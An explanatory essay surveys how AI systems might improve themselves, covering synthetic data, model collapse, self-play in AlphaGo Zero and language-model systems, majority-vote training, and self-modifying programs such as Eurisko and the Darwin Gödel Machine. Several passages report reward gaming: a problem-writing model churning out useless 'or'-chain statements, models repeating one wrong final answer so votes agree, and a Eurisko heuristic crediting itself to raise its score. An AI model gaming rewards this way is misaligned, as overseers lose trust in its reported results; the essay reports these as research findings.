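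Suppose a program sees 100 flips of a coin, counts 60 heads and estimates that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. It then simulates a million flips with that probability and learns from those. Its new estimate will almost certainly be between 59.8% and 60.2%, which looks precise. But the simulated flips contain no information about the coin that wasn't in the first hundred, so if the coin is fair, the program is still wrong by about ten percentage points.

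A chatbot that trains on its own text is in the same position. A successor that learns to match that text perfectly is the same chatbot, while an imperfect match changes the chatbot without ensuring that it improves. The chatbot nominally reaches grade 3, above AlphaZero, because it supplies its own prompts, text and training target.

It may also get worse. Suppose the chatbot mentions a rare disease in one sentence out of a thousand and writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and a successor that learned only from those sentences might never mention it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the methods, calls this gradual loss of diversity "model collapse". R-Zero filters its questions, but when Wang and colleagues ran it for fifteen rounds, its accuracy on held-out problems also declined after peaking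 in the fourth.

Researchers disagree about how easily collapse happens. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes it as highly sensitive to even a small share of AI-written data. Zenil and colleagues say that the share alone doesn't determine the outcome, because replacing old data with synthetic data can have very different effects from adding synthetic data to the old. In their simplest model, a fraction α of each round's training data comes from the world and the rest from the AI itself. Each round multiplies the gap between the AI and the world by 1 − α. With α at 10%, about 35% of the original gap is left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty.

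The error can disappear even if the fraction of outside data falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. If the fraction goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds. But if it starts at 10% and halves each round, about 81% of the error remains however long the process runs. A learner may therefore need very little contact with the world in any one round, provided the total of the fractions grows without limit. These figures are only illustrative, because the model assumes that the outside data are accurate and that training reproduces the mixture exactly.

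### What computation can add

AlphaZero seems to refute the objection. It produced a large network with superhuman skill from only the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an apparent paradox, since standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

Their explanation is that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of Go already settle the best move in every position, so playing games adds nothing. A real player can't work through all the possibilities, so the games are very informative. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics imply the theorems, but a mathematician still has to find the proofs.

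The paper also uses Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Patterns called gliders appear and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules to every cell, but one with limited power does better to learn about gliders, and so learns something that isn't written in the program that produced the data.

Finzi and colleagues use "epiplexity" for the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough way to estimate it is to train a model on the data and add up the gap between its current and final prediction error throughout training. The total is low for a list of random passwords, where the error barely falls because there is nothing to learn, and for a simple repeated pattern, where the error falls almost at once. Data with a lot of learnable structure give a higher total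 because the error keeps falling for a long time. A high total doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

The Go program can learn from its own games because the rules give it perfect feedback and self-play gives it new problems as it improves. It reaches grade 2, and although it did not supply its own feedback, method or hardware, people had to supply them only once.

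A theorem prover with a proof checker comes close to this. In Schaul's imagined example, an agent tries to prove statements from a fixed collection and earns a point for each new proof that the checker accepts. It also invents lemmas, smaller results that help with later proofs, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The checker rejects invalid proofs, but it doesn't measure whether a theorem is important. An agent that earned points for proving any true statement could earn them forever with 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. The fixed collection prevents this, but people chose it. This puts the prover between grades 1 and 2.

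Zenil and colleagues accept most of this reply. They agree that different methods can make different parts of the same information usable, and they count proof checkers as a proper source of correction. The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest, because Zenil and colleagues are discussing information about the world, while the reply is about what a limited learner can do with information it already has.

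### Facts that only observation supplies

The reply works when the answer is already implicit in something the system has. The rules of Go imply good play, but not which opening a particular opponent will choose tomorrow. Similarly, if nothing in the records bears on whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin, someone has to check, because no amount of thinking about medicine will reveal it.

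A brilliant scientist with a library but no laboratory could find contradictions between papers, derive consequences nobody had noticed and design better experiments. Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from observations Tycho Brahe had already made, and the world's existing data probably contain many more such discoveries. But if two theories fit every measurement so far and differ only at a temperature nobody has tried, she could calculate what each predicts but not find out which is right. She supplies her own problems and much of her own method but lacks fresh experience, so she doesn't fit anywhere on the scale of grades.

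Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for millennia, and asks what knowledge they might have produced. They might well have produced a lot of mathematics but little reliable chemistry, because chemistry depends on experiments. A simulator could replace some experiments, but only to the extent that earlier measurements had made it accurate.

The limit may be less severe for AI research. An AI system can test a new training method by running it on a computer, and the result is a real observation about training methods. The experiments still need chips, but not telescopes or hospital patients.

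### Silver and Sutton on learning from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI systems should learn directly from their own experience of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that it doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They expect future agents to learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own actions and their consequences.

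They also object to using human judgement as the reward. If an expert approves or rejects an agent's proposals in advance, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could be a person's report that the cake tasted good, rather than an expert's approval of the recipe before it was baked.

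Their best argument comes from the history of science. An agent that learned to reason from human texts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from texts of 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world. An agent without such tests would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The argument is convincing for physics but weaker for mathematics and software, where a program can do the testing.

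Silver and Sutton's main recent example is from mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can learn from its own attempts, but the checker's feedback is much more like a game's clear score than like the feedback available in a hospital. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type didn't progress from simulations with clear rewards to the open-ended problems of real life.

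Silver and Sutton think the world is full of suitable rewards, such as profit, exam results and heart rate, but Dupoux and colleagues say that well-specified rewards are rare in natural settings. An agent that maximised exam results, for instance, might drill students on past papers and teach them little. Silver and Sutton would let users say what they want and report how satisfied they are, and would adjust the reward to match. This is sensible, but people would still supply some of the feedback, though perhaps only a little.

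Both authors have since founded companies to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London and build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion before it had an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). In an interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one. But the company will rely on Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). By September it had added six "cofounders", according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

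Sutton presented the argument in a recorded talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), and then founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains many other agents, so every model of it is a rough approximation that needs constant correction.

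The interviewers pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers build those simulators and fix them when they turn out to be wrong. He would rather have agents build and correct simulators from their own experience, which is close to Silver's plan. He also asked who would generate the synthetic data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. His question is a good test of self-sufficiency, though a laboratory whose AI systems already write most of its code might do better on it than he expects.

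### Do current models keep learning?

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is deployed. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", and that human experts have to build a new model when conditions change too much. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) contrasts such models with a physician, who improves with every patient. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder.

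The podcast's interviewers objected that chatbots store memories of their users and adapt to the conversation. Sutton answered that "their weights never change". But a footnote in his paper with Silver says that a reinforcement learner may adapt by any means, including changing its weights or using feedback within its context. On that broader definition, an agent that keeps notes on its failed attempts and then does better is learning. However, it can't form new concepts this way as thoroughly as it could through training, and it loses the benefit if the notes disappear.

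The weights of some deployed models do change. Javed accepted that Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models from its users' behaviour and that this is continual learning. He considers it inefficient because it pools data from thousands of people and can't teach one person's copy something specific.

Cursor needs the large batches because of catastrophic forgetting. If a program adjusts all of a network's weights to fit one new example, it can damage what the network knew before. Sutton says this is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own rate of change, so that most barely move, and keep adding new units with random weights to preserve the network's ability to learn. He and his colleagues have published the second method as an algorithm called continual backprop. But Javed doesn't think developers can add these methods to an existing model, so Oak Lab would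 have to train a large one from scratch to show that the methods work at that scale. Both men were speaking to investors about their new company, so their claims call for some caution. The Decoder notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can advance much further.

Continual learning may matter less to the improvement loop than either side suggests. A laboratory can collect what its models did this year and train next year's model on it, so the laboratory learns even if no single model does. This currently depends on engineers, which is why Dupoux and colleagues don't regard the model as an autonomous learner. If AI systems took over the engineers' work, the laboratory as a whole could reach grade 4 with models whose weights never changed during use. It would learn in steps, each lasting one generation time.

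Sample efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, could be a bigger obstacle. Dupoux and colleagues say that learning by trial and error often takes huge numbers of attempts even for simple tasks. AlphaProof could use 100 million proofs because a computer can check proofs quickly and many at once. At one attempt a second, 100 million attempts take a little over three years. At one a day, which would be fast for many laboratory experiments, they take about 274,000 years. Running experiments in parallel would save time but cost more. People can relearn even basic skills from modest experience. Javed mentions patients who lose the sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet.

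Biological evolution learned very inefficiently but still produced those patients' brains. It also comes closer than any AI system to supplying all five inputs. Organisms set problems for one another, their lives provide the experience, and survival and reproduction provide the feedback. The learning method also changed, since evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Organisms build their own bodies too, although the sunlight and raw materials come from outside.

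Dupoux and colleagues would copy this arrangement, with a slow outer process that selects the starting state and the controller, and a fast inner one in which each agent learns from experience. This would take a lot of time and computation, because each step of the outer process can finish only after whole lifetimes of inner learning, even if those lifetimes are simulated.

Evolution's feedback rewards only reproduction. Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations, which is an improvement by that standard, though an observer who cares about sight would call it a decline. Intelligence increased only in lineages where its benefits for reproduction outweighed its drawbacks, and evolution took more than three billion years to produce an animal that could do mathematics. A learner can therefore supply almost everything for itself and still improve extremely slowly.

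## Systems that learn from problems they set themselves

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero, is still the clearest success for a learner that makes its own problems. It began with random moves and learned only from games against itself, whereas the original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had begun by imitating expert players. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* in October 2017 and gave a practical reason for doing without human knowledge, which for some problems is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

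### Self-play and search in AlphaGo Zero

Self-play, or learning from games against copies of oneself, doesn't guarantee improvement, because two beginners who only play each other can keep making the same mistakes. AlphaGo Zero also needed search to find better moves than its first guess. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move in training, the program used the network to try out about 1,600 continuations, which took 0.4 seconds. It concentrated on moves that looked good or that it had hardly tried.

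Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones eight moves later, so it spends 80% of its effort on B. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to match the search, which here means raising B from 10% towards 80%. They also trained it to predict the winner of each finished game. Both goals went into one number that training tried to reduce:

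loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's prediction of z. For each move, π is the probability from the search and p is the probability from the network. The full formula has another term that keeps the weights small. If the player lost, the first part of the loss would be 2.56 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.16 for a prediction of −0.6. No person supplied either target, since z came from the rules and π from the search. Training improved the network, which in turn improved the next round of searches.

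After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic method but started from human games, was rated 4,858. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055. So even after 40 days, search found far better moves than the network did alone, and the network could still learn from them.

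The team also trained a network of the same design on human games, which gave it a faster start but limited how well it played. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals hadn't known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

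The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that the program had started from a blank slate. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), he said it combined learning with prior human knowledge, and pointed out that it couldn't play variations of the game without further training. Silver and colleagues list much of this knowledge themselves. They gave the program the rules, the legal moves, a scoring method that works even on unfinished games, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. They also tuned the search settings. Marcus is right about the blank slate, but this knowledge didn't include which moves were good.

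*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, worked without predefined rules. Something outside the program still had to determine who had won. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program without search, and it reached about the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on seven graphics chips. Search is therefore not essential to training, but a reliable result at the end of each game seems to be.

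Go's exact rules let a computer work out the consequences of any move and determine who won, millions of times, with very little computation each time. Self-play also sets the right difficulty automatically. An opponent of equal strength wins about half the games, however strong both players become, so the results stay informative. Language models have no such opponent when they write proofs, programs or essays, so their developers have had to find substitutes.

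### Generate, judge, keep, retrain

A language model can train on its own output. It generates many answers, a checker filters them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that pass. Reinforcement learning works similarly, by raising the probability of high-scoring answers. Training this way helps only if the answers that pass are better than the average answer. When the model judges its own answers, the improvement depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the model is at judging answers than at producing them.

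Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Its check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Answers that pass this check | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Answers that pass a check that can't tell them apart | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The last row assumes that the useless check passes half of all answers, but any other fraction would also leave the share of right answers at 40%. How much a check changes that share depends on the ratio between its pass rates for right and wrong answers. A check that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, each round. If the retrained model reproduced the kept answers perfectly and the check stayed as good, the share would rise from 40% to 75%, then 93%, then 98%.

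In practice the check tends to become less effective, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones it misses, and training makes the model produce more of them. If the check passes 90% of the right answers and 90% of the remaining wrong ones, the second round leaves the model at 75% correct. An exact verifier avoids this problem, but it can't help with a question the model never gets right, because there are no correct answers to keep.

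*Mind the Gap* (2024), which gave the first formal statement of the generation-verification gap, measured it for models of many sizes on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. When Qwen-1.5 models labelled answers as correct or incorrect straight away, the relative gap was −1.6% for the smallest model, 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A negative gap means that filtering made the answers worse. When the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step first, its gap was 1.8%. A model's ability to improve itself can therefore depend on how its developers ask it to check its work.

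Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. This advantage is likely to be large when checking involves a different calculation from the original, and small when both rely on the same memory. For example, a model that gets the date of a battle wrong will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its answer.

The training target can also limit how much a model improves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a method called SPIN, in which a model learns to make its answers more like human ones than its previous version's answers were. In theory, the model's answers converge on the human data. Once the two are indistinguishable, there is nothing left to learn, so this form of self-play cannot take the model beyond the human examples.

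### Absolute Zero and its Python judge

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write and solve programming exercises. Each exercise leaves out a program, its input or its output, and the model has to work out the missing part. For a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, the model may have to predict the output for [3, 1, 3], find an input that produces [1, 3], or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. Software runs every proposed Python program, rejects those that crash or give different results when run twice, and checks the model's answers. Any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

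To keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty, the system rewards the model for writing ones that it finds hard but can sometimes solve. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the reward for writing it is 0.75. If it succeeds in all eight or none, the reward is zero. As the model improves, the old problems become too easy and earn less reward, which pushes it towards writing harder ones. This partly replaces the equally matched opponent that a system has when it plays Go against itself.

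The researchers started the process with a single program that returned its input. The average score of their 7-billion-parameter coding model across coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best similar model in their comparison, which had trained on 57,000 problems prepared by people, scored 48.6. The self-trained model gained 5 points in coding and 15 in maths, although it had practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that its general reasoning improved, but the training could also have brought out mathematical ability the model already had.

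The "zero" in the name refers only to the exercises. The model had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, and people chose the three kinds of exercise and provided the Python software. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The smallest seemed to level off on the kinds of task it had trained on, while the other two were still improving. A Llama model similar in size to the middle one gained only about 3 points, slightly less than it did with problems prepared by people.

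### Replacing the judge with a vote

Python can't check the answers to most questions, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's most common answer as correct. It uses two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each ten times. The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The Challenger loses reward for writing many similar questions in one batch.

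In the paper's main results, a model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on seven maths tests from 42.6 to 49.9, although the abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 6.5 points. The Solver reached 45.0 with questions from a Challenger that had no special training, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on the Challenger improving. The score on AIME 2025, one of the hardest tests, fell from 10.3 to 9.6.

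The improvement didn't last. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, and the 4-billion model improved for three rounds before it declined sharply. Developers can't tell from the votes when performance has peaked, so they need a human input, a separate test with known answers, to stop at the right time.

Test-time reinforcement learning uses votes more directly, by training on the exam questions themselves without their answers. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the model trains on 32 of the attempts. The researchers ran this separately on each benchmark, with 80 training episodes for the AIME 2024 maths competition. People still chose the questions, and a higher score on them doesn't show that the model would do equally well on others.

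### Why voting stops working

Training on majority votes works when a model's wrong answers differ from each other. If the model is right 40% of the time and its other answers are scattered, the right answer wins the vote and training raises that 40% towards 100%. But if half of its answers are the same mistake, training lowers the 40% towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on majority votes drives the model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

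This gives a rough ceiling. Suppose the most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. If learning to answer one question had no effect on the others, training on the majority vote would raise the model's score to 60% at most. In practice, learning to answer one question can help with another. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small maths model sometimes learned to solve problems that its initial votes had got wrong. On other problems it lost correct answers it had started with because, according to the paper, training repeatedly rewarded wrong majority answers.

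*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicted that self-training would help for as long as the majority answer was better than a typical single answer. Self-training did help at first, but with long enough training the model learned to give consistent answers at the expense of correct ones, and its performance collapsed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how this can happen. The model writes a reasonable-looking solution, then puts the same wrong answer in the final answer box every time. Because all the attempts agree, each earns the full reward. The reasoning stays fairly intact, and scores on coding and general knowledge hardly change.

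Rewarding a model for confidence has much the same weakness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on how certain the model was of its own words. Under long training, the majority-vote reward stayed stable for only one of the models tested, a small Qwen model specialised in maths. The confidence reward failed for every model, and the Qwen model collapsed after about 200 steps with it.

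The failures are common but not inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that votes can sometimes replace real verification, and calls the question of when they do "unsettled". Voting may well be good enough for a short period of training on problems a model nearly understands, but it is much less promising for a loop that has to run for years without anyone checking the answers.

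### Model collapse

Model collapse can happen even when nothing rewards a model for being wrong. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024 by training each generation of a model on the previous one's output. The usual reply is that collapse happens because the original data is discarded with each generation, and that developers have no reason to discard it.

For example, a program might estimate the average height of a population by measuring 100 people. If heights typically vary by 10 cm around the average, the estimate will be off by about 1 cm. The program then generates 100 imaginary heights around that estimate, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats. Each round adds a new random error of about 1 cm. These errors partly cancel, but after 100 rounds the estimate is typically off by about 10 cm.

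If the program instead keeps all the earlier heights, including the real ones, each new error has less influence than the last. The first imaginary batch makes up half of the data when it is added, the next a third, and the one after that a quarter. The typical error never rises above about 1.3 cm, however long the process runs. Keeping the data prevents a collapse, at least in this case, but as with the simulated coin flips earlier, the extra data never bring the error below the original 1 cm.

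The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that training on AI-written data must ruin a model, but a weaker defence of self-improvement, which needs the new data to be better than the old. Filtering with a reliable verifier can improve the data, but it can also reduce variety. For example, if a proof checker accepts short algebraic proofs more often than long geometric ones, training on the accepted proofs may cause the model to lose most of its ability in geometry, even though every proof was correct.

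### Keeping the problems useful

The strongest systems of 2026 were mostly designed to keep the problems they set themselves from getting worse. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. They collected 3,323 statements to prove and gave three roles to copies of a prover with 7 billion parameters. A Solver tries to prove the statements, a Conjecturer writes an easier, related problem for each one still unsolved, and a Guide scores these new problems for relevance and clarity.

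The Conjecturer gets the highest reward for a relevant problem that the Solver can solve only occasionally. Without the Guide, it learned to get rewards for useless problems. More than 80% of its statements ended in long chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original statements. The Solver could prove many of the Conjecturer's statements, which gave it plenty to train on, but this training did little to help it with the original problems.

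With the Guide, the system kept improving for 200 rounds. The small prover eventually solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per problem, but it had millions of attempts and trained on the same problems. The researchers estimated that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, and they warn that these estimates can vary by about 1.1%.

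The researchers also tried leaving the Conjecturer untrained. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the Conjecturer could write, and progress slowed. In another experiment, the Solver's training method made it almost completely predictable, so it proved a given problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer earned rewards for problems of medium difficulty, and with none left, it stopped learning too. In Go, playing an equal opponent prevents this kind of failure automatically, but here the researchers had to find a training method that avoided it.

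Other projects have addressed the same weakness. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that questions could look different while exercising the same skill, or could return to old themes a few rounds later, so penalizing similar wording within one batch wasn't enough. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) put a few human examples back into the R-Zero process to keep it on course. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a study that concluded that self-play collapses unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the rewards to something real.

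*MM-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to models that work with images. One copy of the model invents a scene and a question about it, another writes code to draw the scene, and a third answers the question from the picture. This training needs no collection of photographs, but a model can't learn from the drawings what a real street looks like unless it already knows enough to draw one.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) goes furthest in removing human data, because it doesn't start from a pretrained model. One network, which starts with random weights, writes short programs for a very simple computer. Another tries to predict the strings of data that the programs produce. The networks discovered some recognisable mathematical sequences and learned to pick up patterns from earlier in a string. The researchers call it an initial proof of concept. Such a system could learn a lot about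 general patterns, but it can't learn facts about the world this way, such as the capital of France.

The table shows what people still supplied in the main experiments.

| System | Source of the problems | Judge | Also supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own games | The rules of Go | Network design and search settings |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Pretrained model, three kinds of exercise, one starting program |
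| R-Zero | The Challenger | Majority vote | Pretrained model, choice of maths as the subject, tests that show when to stop |
| TTRL | Existing benchmarks | Majority vote | Pretrained model and the benchmark questions |
| Bailey and colleagues' prover | 3,323 existing statements and easier versions of them | Lean | Pretrained prover and the Guide's instructions |
| Zero-data pretraining | Programs written by a network | The data that follow in each string | The simple computer and the training method |

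The Guide's instructions took more human work than the table suggests. The researchers did a long trial run, read the problems it produced, and told the Guide to give lower scores to problems with the faults they noticed. They also used other companies' AI models to remove impossible statements and to teach the Guide to write its scores in the right format. People can do this kind of work once and then leave the system alone, as they did with AlphaGo Zero. But Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide would also have to learn for the system to solve the hardest problems, because what makes a practice problem useful will change as the Solver improves.

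### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues questioned whether reinforcement learning gives language models any new reasoning ability. They compared models before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, an effect known as sharpening.

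Suppose a model solves problems X and Y in 1% of attempts each. After training, it solves X 60% of the time and never solves Y. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 1% to 30%, but the original model had a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* notes that models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correct answers, and that they can also improve because the test questions were in their training data. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and much of the work on voting used Qwen models, so some of the gains may reflect what those models learned in pretraining. Llama's much smaller gain in the Absolute Zero experiments is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

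AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became stronger than every human player, so almost all of its skill came from training. This shows that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen skills a system already has. The dispute is about language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge and usually go through a much shorter period of reinforcement learning relative to that knowledge.

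Bailey and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on the other side. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of their problems in 4 million attempts in total, or about 1,200 for each problem in the full set. Their self-play system solved almost 10% of those 1,346, though it had 8 million attempts, some of them on practice problems. This shows that practice on easier problems can reach solutions that direct training missed, though the original model might have found them with more attempts. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a statement on each attempt would still have an 89% chance of failing 1,200 times in a row.

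The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because making simple skills more reliable can produce more complex ones. Suppose a proof requires ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 60% of the time, and can then start to learn from problems in which that proof is itself one step. Each round only makes existing skills more reliable, but the model ends up solving problems it could almost never have solved at the start. This can continue only if there is a series of suitable problems leading from what the model can do now to what it can't do yet.

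### How long the improvement lasts

Board games allow the longest unaided improvement, because the rules determine the result of every game and the opponent improves with the player. Formal mathematics is next best, because a proof checker stays reliable however clever the proofs become and mathematics won't run out of problems, though something has to choose the fruitful ones. Programming is similar when a computer can run the code and compare its output with an exact answer. It is harder when the aim is to write software that people will find useful, since a program can pass all its tests and still not do what its users need.

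Improvement stops much sooner when the model has to judge itself. R-Zero improved for a few rounds on maths questions with definite answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out that when a language model has to grade essays or research proposals, the judge's ability limits how far the training can go. Some researchers are trying to train the judges too, but this helps only if there is a reliable way to tell which judgements are better. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes fully self-driven improvement in language models as "an open direction".

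Even with an exact verifier, progress levels off. Bailey and colleagues describe theirs with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C attempts, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the number of attempts needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the system is 91% of the way from R₀ to A after 10 × M attempts and 99% of the way after 100 × M. Each further gain therefore takes more attempts than the last, whereas in a runaway the gains would arrive faster and faster.

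This ceiling applies to one small model and one set of problems, so we can't infer from it where larger models would stop. Almost all the language models in these experiments had fewer than 15 billion parameters. In both the Absolute Zero and R-Zero experiments, larger models improved for longer, and the most advanced systems are probably much larger. A better starting model may raise the ceiling, but making one takes new pretraining, more chips or a better method of learning, and none of the self-play systems described here could supply those for itself.

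## Programs that rewrite their own code or training

A student who memorises another twenty French words has learned more, but if she discovers that flashcards let her memorise thirty words an hour instead of twenty, she will learn faster from then on. AlphaGo Zero and R-Zero learned a great deal from problems they set themselves, but engineers wrote their training programs, which did not change during training. A program that could revise its own methods might learn faster as it went along, because a better method might also be better at finding methods. Programmers have been trying to build one since the 1970s.

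### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any idea that has proved useful. It stored them in the same format as the ideas they acted on, so a heuristic could revise other heuristics or itself. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when it helped find something valuable. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet of spaceships that won a tournament of the war game Traveller, and it won again the next year under different rules. But Lenat had regularly reviewed its results and steered it away from bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

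One of Eurisko's heuristics reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something good. Eurisko also eventually ran short of new ideas. Lenat concluded that it lacked the everyday knowledge that would have suggested where to look next, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

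Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes its own code only when it has a proof that the change is worthwhile. While one part of the machine works on its task, another searches for a proof that making a particular change now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching further. The proof must start from axioms that describe the machine's code, hardware, surroundings and goal. When the search finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which may include rewriting the proof searcher. If the axioms are true, no rewrite can lower the expected reward.

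Hardly any useful change has such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. This sounds helpful, but the tool may suit one agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task. A proof would need a theorem about how a network with billions of weights reacts to the tool, and an exact description of the tasks the agent will meet. Nobody has either. Schmidhuber named the machine after Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorem implies a further limit. Some changes could be beneficial without being provably so, and the machine would never make them.

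### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial and error. It starts with a single coding agent: the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus a short Python program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks, and the more promising versions attempt up to 200. The system keeps every version that can still edit code, even if it scores poorly.

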